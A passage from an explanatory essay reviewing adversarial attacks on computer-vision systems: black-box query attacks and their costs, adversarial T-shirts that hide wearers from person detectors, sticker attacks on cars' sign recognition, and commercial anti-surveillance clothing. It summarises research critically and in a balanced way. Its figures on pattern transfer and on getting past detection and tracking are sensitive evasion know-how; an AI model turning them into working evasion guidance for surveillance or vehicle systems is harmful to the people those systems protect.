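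Abdullah Al-Dujaili and Una-May O'Reilly at MIT developed SignHunter. Their 2019 preprint, *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, acknowledges funding from the lab. SignHunter uses scores but estimates only whether each pixel value should go up or down. It starts with a guess for all the values and reverses the whole guess, then each half, then each quarter, and so on, keeping every reversal that helps the attack. The published version, *Sign Bits Are All You Need For Black-box Attacks* (2020), reports averages of 12 queries on MNIST and 579 on ImageNet.

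The MNIST figure is partly explained by the attack's freedom to change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the same limit, the attack did much worse against an MNIST model whose training had included adversarial examples. That model still classified 91% of the altered pictures correctly, even though the attack could use up to 5,000 queries on each. A similarly trained CIFAR-10 model kept only 47% accuracy. An ImageNet network trained to resist transfer attacks got 91% of pictures wrong after 1,000 queries. Training can therefore protect a model from query attacks, but how well it does so varies greatly, and a model trained to resist transfer attacks may still be vulnerable to query attacks.

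### Are query attacks practical?

All of these experiments used networks that the researchers had trained or downloaded and could query freely. Chen and colleagues mention a successful attack on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-recognition service, but another group carried it out by transferring adversarial images from a different model. The experiments are only weak evidence about what an attacker could do to a commercial service.

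The cost of queries is one obstacle to these attacks. If a service charged a tenth of a cent per picture, an average ImageNet attack would cost about $2,200 with ZOO and $14 with AutoZOOM, which largely removed this obstacle for attacks that use scores. If the service returned only its decision, Sign-OPT would cost $30 for an even chance of success on one picture, and ZO-ADMM would cost about $1,500 to obtain one chosen label.

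An attacker also risks detection by sending thousands of nearly identical versions of one picture, which few ordinary customers would do. A provider could notice this by comparing each query with recent ones. The papers count queries but do not test whether a provider would detect them, so a low count is only a rough guide to how easily an attack would go unnoticed.

Later researchers still considered the number of queries a serious problem. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) wrote that most hard-label attacks need an impractical number of queries. Their attack uses a second model, controlled by the attacker, to guide the search. They tested it with limits of only 100 and 250 queries and reported about five times the success rate of the methods they compared it with. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization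 for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) kept Sign-OPT's single-query test and added momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next. This group, which shares no members with the T-shirt or Sign-OPT teams, reported better efficiency than 13 other attacks but still described the number of queries needed as a major obstacle to practical use.

Researchers have also questioned whether real attackers use such methods. Giovanni Apruzzese and five co-authors from universities and industry addressed this in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2023). They could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews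 supposedly real-world cases and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to do the same with malicious intent.

Some reasons for this scepticism apply less to image services. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient-based attacks are impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, partly because outsiders are not meant to query them, whereas a public image-recognition service exists to answer such queries. Attackers may also manage without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best ones, a cruder version of what query attacks do. The lack of known cases is good evidence that such attacks are rare, but it does not show that they would fail.

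These methods are easier to justify as testing tools, though for a narrower range of uses than the researchers suggested. A company testing its own model can send millions of queries without worrying about detection, but it also has the weights and can usually run a white-box attack much more efficiently. Query attacks are most useful to testers without the weights, such as outside auditors or customers who bought a model from a supplier, and for testing models that have no gradient to compute, such as decision trees.

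## What the T-shirt shows about cameras in use

Some researchers and many press reports took the T-shirt's success against two detectors as a sign that surveillance cameras already in use are insecure. Hu, for example, wrote that the cardboard patch and the T-shirt pose a considerable threat to widely deployed security systems. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The result holds for people and places outside the test.
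2. The detectors in use have the same weaknesses as the two that the shirt fooled.
3. Missing a person in some frames is enough to defeat a surveillance system.
4. Somebody has a reason to wear such a shirt.

### Does the result hold outside the test?

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) reviewed human testing in seven papers on adversarial hats, glasses, patches and clothing in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*. They counted five subjects in the T-shirt paper, which described them only by gender. None of the papers that gave a number had more than ten subjects. Clothing tests rarely varied the wearer's height or weight, so readers cannot tell whether these matter. They might well matter for a shirt, because a tight fit stretches the print.

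The count of five looks too low for the published paper, since the tests of angle and distance alone used five new people. The sample was still small, though. The main physical result comes from 928 frames, but neighbouring frames of one person in one hallway are nearly identical, so the 24 videos are a better guide to the sample size. Xu and colleagues also shot all their footage on an iPhone X, while surveillance cameras usually hang higher and often compress their video more.

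Other teams got similar results. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, photographed one person in several printed shirts at ten locations. The patterns designed to fool YOLOv2 succeeded about 50% of the time. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports success rates of up to 100% against YOLOv2 for people standing still and 77% for people moving. Hu copied the T-shirt's pattern from the paper and filmed three people turning slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away. The pattern worked when they faced the camera and weakened as they turned. These tests were small too, but together they are good evidence that a printed shirt can hide someone from YOLOv2 when they face the camera at close range.

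Xu and colleagues found that modelling wrinkles helped, whereas Wu and colleagues found that it made their shirts worse, apparently because it made the pattern harder to optimize. The results could differ because Wu and colleagues simulated random crumpling and took still photographs, while Xu and colleagues measured the wrinkles of a real shirt and filmed people walking. Modelling wrinkles with a spline therefore plausibly helps when the wearer is moving, but only one team's experiments support this.

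Wu and colleagues also investigated why printed patterns work less well than digital ones. They printed photographs of people, laid small paper patterns on them, and photographed the result. These "paper dolls" had no cloth and did not move, yet the patterns worked only slightly better on them than on full-size posters. Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the loss comes from the camera, through pixelation, compression and other processing. If so, a shirt's success on phone footage may not predict its success on a surveillance camera.

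The T-shirt worked from only a narrow range of angles because of its design. Hu made cloth covered in a repeating texture, any piece of which can fool the detector, so it matters less which part the camera sees. A T-shirt made from this cloth succeeded against YOLOv2 in 74% of frames, averaged over a full turn and over detection thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. It almost always worked from the front and back, but was weaker from the side, where less cloth is visible. The success rate still fell with distance, from 79% at 1.6 metres to 26% at 7 metres.

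### Do the detectors in use have the same weaknesses?

Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and YOLOv2 from 2016, so a camera system sold today probably uses a newer detector. Its maker also keeps the weights private, so a designer would have to develop the shirt's pattern on a model they could obtain, and the pattern would then have to work on the camera's detector too. The T-shirt's pattern transferred poorly even between its two target detectors.

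Wu and colleagues found much better transfer in digital tests. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses people or draws wrong boxes. A pattern made against YOLOv2 lowered the score of one version of Faster R-CNN from 82 to 22, while a plain grey patch lowered it only to 50. Most of that advantage disappeared when the patterns were printed, and their YOLOv2 shirts did not transfer well to other detectors.

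Hu's physical tests show that how well an attack transfers to other detectors depends heavily on the detector it was designed against. The table gives success rates averaged over the same range of thresholds.

| Clothes made against | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | 52% | 70% | 1% | 4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 62% | 24% | 93% | 85% |
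| Mask R-CNN | 55% | 36% | 87% | 86% |

Clothes designed against YOLOv2 never fooled Faster R-CNN, but clothes designed against Faster R-CNN fooled YOLOv2 in 62% of frames. An attack designed against one detector can therefore sometimes work well on another. However, all four detectors were trained on COCO, so they are probably more similar to each other than to a commercial detector.

Later work suggests that newer detectors still have this weakness. *AdvTiles* (2026) describes clothing that evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) covers detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. Its 116 videos of groups of two to four volunteers yielded 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images, and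 the clothing evaded several of these detectors in a variety of scenes.

Added defences have not solved the problem either. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of shirts and trousers defeated several of them. The detectors tested included Faster R-CNN, from 2015, and FCOS, from 2019, so academic tests evidently lag well behind the products on sale.

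Evidence about actual products is scarce and mixed. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a journalist walked in front of an Imou security camera, a consumer model popular in Europe. The camera was set to alert her phone when it detected a person. Every garment from two brands, Yelo Pomelo and AntiAI Clothing, prevented the alert. The same clothes failed against a program that recognises people by their pose. The test was informal and used only one camera, but it shows that clothes sold to the public can fool a consumer security camera.

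The most thorough test of commercial systems was on cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), including Kaidi Xu of the T-shirt project, tested attacks that use stickers to hide road signs from a car's camera. They first reproduced three published attacks on the original research models, with success rates of 61%, 85% and 99%, in line with or better than the published figures. Then they tried such attacks on four car models from leading brands, using stop signs and speed-limit signs.

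Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Some attacks worked every time against a particular car's system, including one whose original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had also found that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system. Laboratory results are therefore a poor predictor of how well an attack will work on a given product, and can overstate or understate its success.

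### Is missing some frames enough?

Suppose a detector misses the wearer in 57% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing him in five frames in a row would be 0.57⁵, or about 6%. The detector would therefore find him at least once in five frames about 94% of the time, and five frames take a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second.

But frames are not independent. The wearer hardly moves in a sixth of a second, so the light, the viewing angle and the folds in the shirt stay almost the same, and a detector that misses him once will probably miss him again. In the extreme case, the shirt would hide him in every frame of 57% of his walks past the camera and in no frame of the others. The detector would then catch him on only 43% of his walks, whether it checked five frames or five hundred.

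Real walks probably fall between these extremes, and the wearer's chances worsen the longer he stays in view. He may start too far away for the pattern to work, and later turn or sit down. The average success rate per frame does not show how many frames in a row the detector misses him, which an intruder would need to know.

The effect of missing the wearer also depends on how the system uses its detections. If a single detection sets off an alarm, misses in other frames hardly matter. Many systems instead use tracking, which links the boxes in successive frames into a path for each person. A tracker can maintain a path through a short gap, typically less than three seconds according to Wang and colleagues, so brief misses may have no effect.

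Tracking can also help the wearer. To avoid false alarms, a tracker may start a path only after several detections in a row. If it required three, and frames were independent, it would start a path for the T-shirt's wearer within five frames only 17% of the time, compared with a 94% chance of detecting him at least once. Within a second of video, it would start a path 79% of the time.

The car systems in the traffic-sign study kept detections in memory for much longer. Once a car detected a sign, it stored the sign and its location until the car had passed it. To hide the sign, an attack therefore had to succeed at every moment when the car could have detected it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each, it hides the sign only 35% of the time. With a 50% chance at each, it hides the sign about once in a thousand attempts.

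Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to account for this memory. The success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the model. A surveillance system cannot copy the design exactly, because people, unlike signs, move, but an alarm that stays on after one detection has the same effect. An attack that prevents detection in only some frames will therefore not defeat many systems. It is more dangerous where a late detection is nearly as bad as none, for example when a car has to brake for a pedestrian.

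### Who has a reason to wear one?

In the usual security scenario, an intruder wants to get past a camera. A brightly patterned shirt is an odd choice for this because he still appears in the recording and a guard may notice him sooner. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, surveyed over 150 papers and concluded that physical attacks usually trade off fooling the model, escaping people's notice, and working under varied conditions. An intruder also has simpler options, such as staying out of the camera's view.

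Still, the shirt could be useful where nobody watches the video unless software raises an alert. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that attackers will appear wherever they can gain from a system's failure. It also illustrates why researchers such as Chen test for the worst case: a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. The T-shirt is useful for such testing even if criminals never use it.

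People who want privacy have a more obvious motive. The artist Simon Weckert designed a "digital camouflage" shirt in response to cameras that Berlin police had installed outside the Kotbusser Tor subway station, the city's first police-run cameras with object recognition. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026), Weckert objects to software that analyses how people move and behave. He worries that a system that detects people lying on the ground could send police to the homeless. At a demonstration, Koebler held the shirt in front of himself and watched the box labelled "PERSON" disappear from the screen, then return when he took the shirt away.

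On this view the wearer is a citizen avoiding surveillance, and the camera's failure is a benefit. Albert and colleagues were sympathetic to this view and saw adversarial attacks as one way to resist systems that governments use to track dissidents and identify protesters. They accepted that people evading the police could use the same attacks, but thought personal freedom outweighed the state's security concerns.

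That sympathy made them more critical of the testing. Activists had already asked several of them about using such attacks in dangerous situations. A shirt that works half the time is enough to prove that a detector has a weakness. But a 57% success rate is far too low for a protester who could go to prison if identified, because he needs a shirt that works every time, on a camera whose software he knows nothing about.

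### Clothing on sale and face recognition

Several companies now sell adversarial clothing. The products in the Mozilla Foundation's review ranged from an $8 mask to a $770 garment by the Italian brand Cap_able. According to Fast Company Middle East, noRecognition, a crowdfunded brand founded by a former chief intelligence officer, promises patterns that scramble 11 computer vision models. Yaacov (2026) reported in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* that other designers use infrared lights and signal-blocking accessories.

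That headline reflects a common confusion between person detection and face recognition. A person detector finds people in an image without identifying them, whereas face recognition identifies someone by comparing their face with stored faces. The T-shirt attacked only person detectors and left the face uncovered. It could interfere with face recognition if a system looked for faces only inside the boxes drawn by a person detector, but it would not affect a system that searches the whole picture.

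In Mozilla Foundation's test, glasses that block or reflect infrared light stopped an iPhone from recognising the journalist's face, but the security camera still detected her as a person. Cap_able tests its clothes on YOLO, a family of object detectors, yet Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that the brand claims invisibility to face recognition. NtechLab, which sells face recognition, responded that its technology works anyway, and fooling an object detector is little evidence against that.

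Some claims are too broad even for person detection. Ravenscroft (2026) wrote in *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* that Weckert's shirt "cannot be detected using AI video systems". Supporting that claim would require tests on far more than one demonstration camera. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports that YOLO identified a Cap_able T-shirt as an orange with up to 75% confidence. This does not show that the wearer was hidden, because a detector can draw one box around an "orange" and another around the person wearing the shirt.

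Live tests of face recognition suggest the same gap between laboratory results and real-world use. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises on working systems and compared the results with earlier computing research. They concluded that digital attacks work well but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition.

The security expert Bruce Schneier worries that adversarial clothing is mostly "security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them. *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier, 2026) argues that nobody should trust it without serious testing, and that even a tested garment may stop working when the software changes. Rachele Didero, Cap_able's founder, also told The New York Sun (*The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*)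 that her garments cannot remain effective forever, though the owner will "still have a beautiful garment with a deep meaning."
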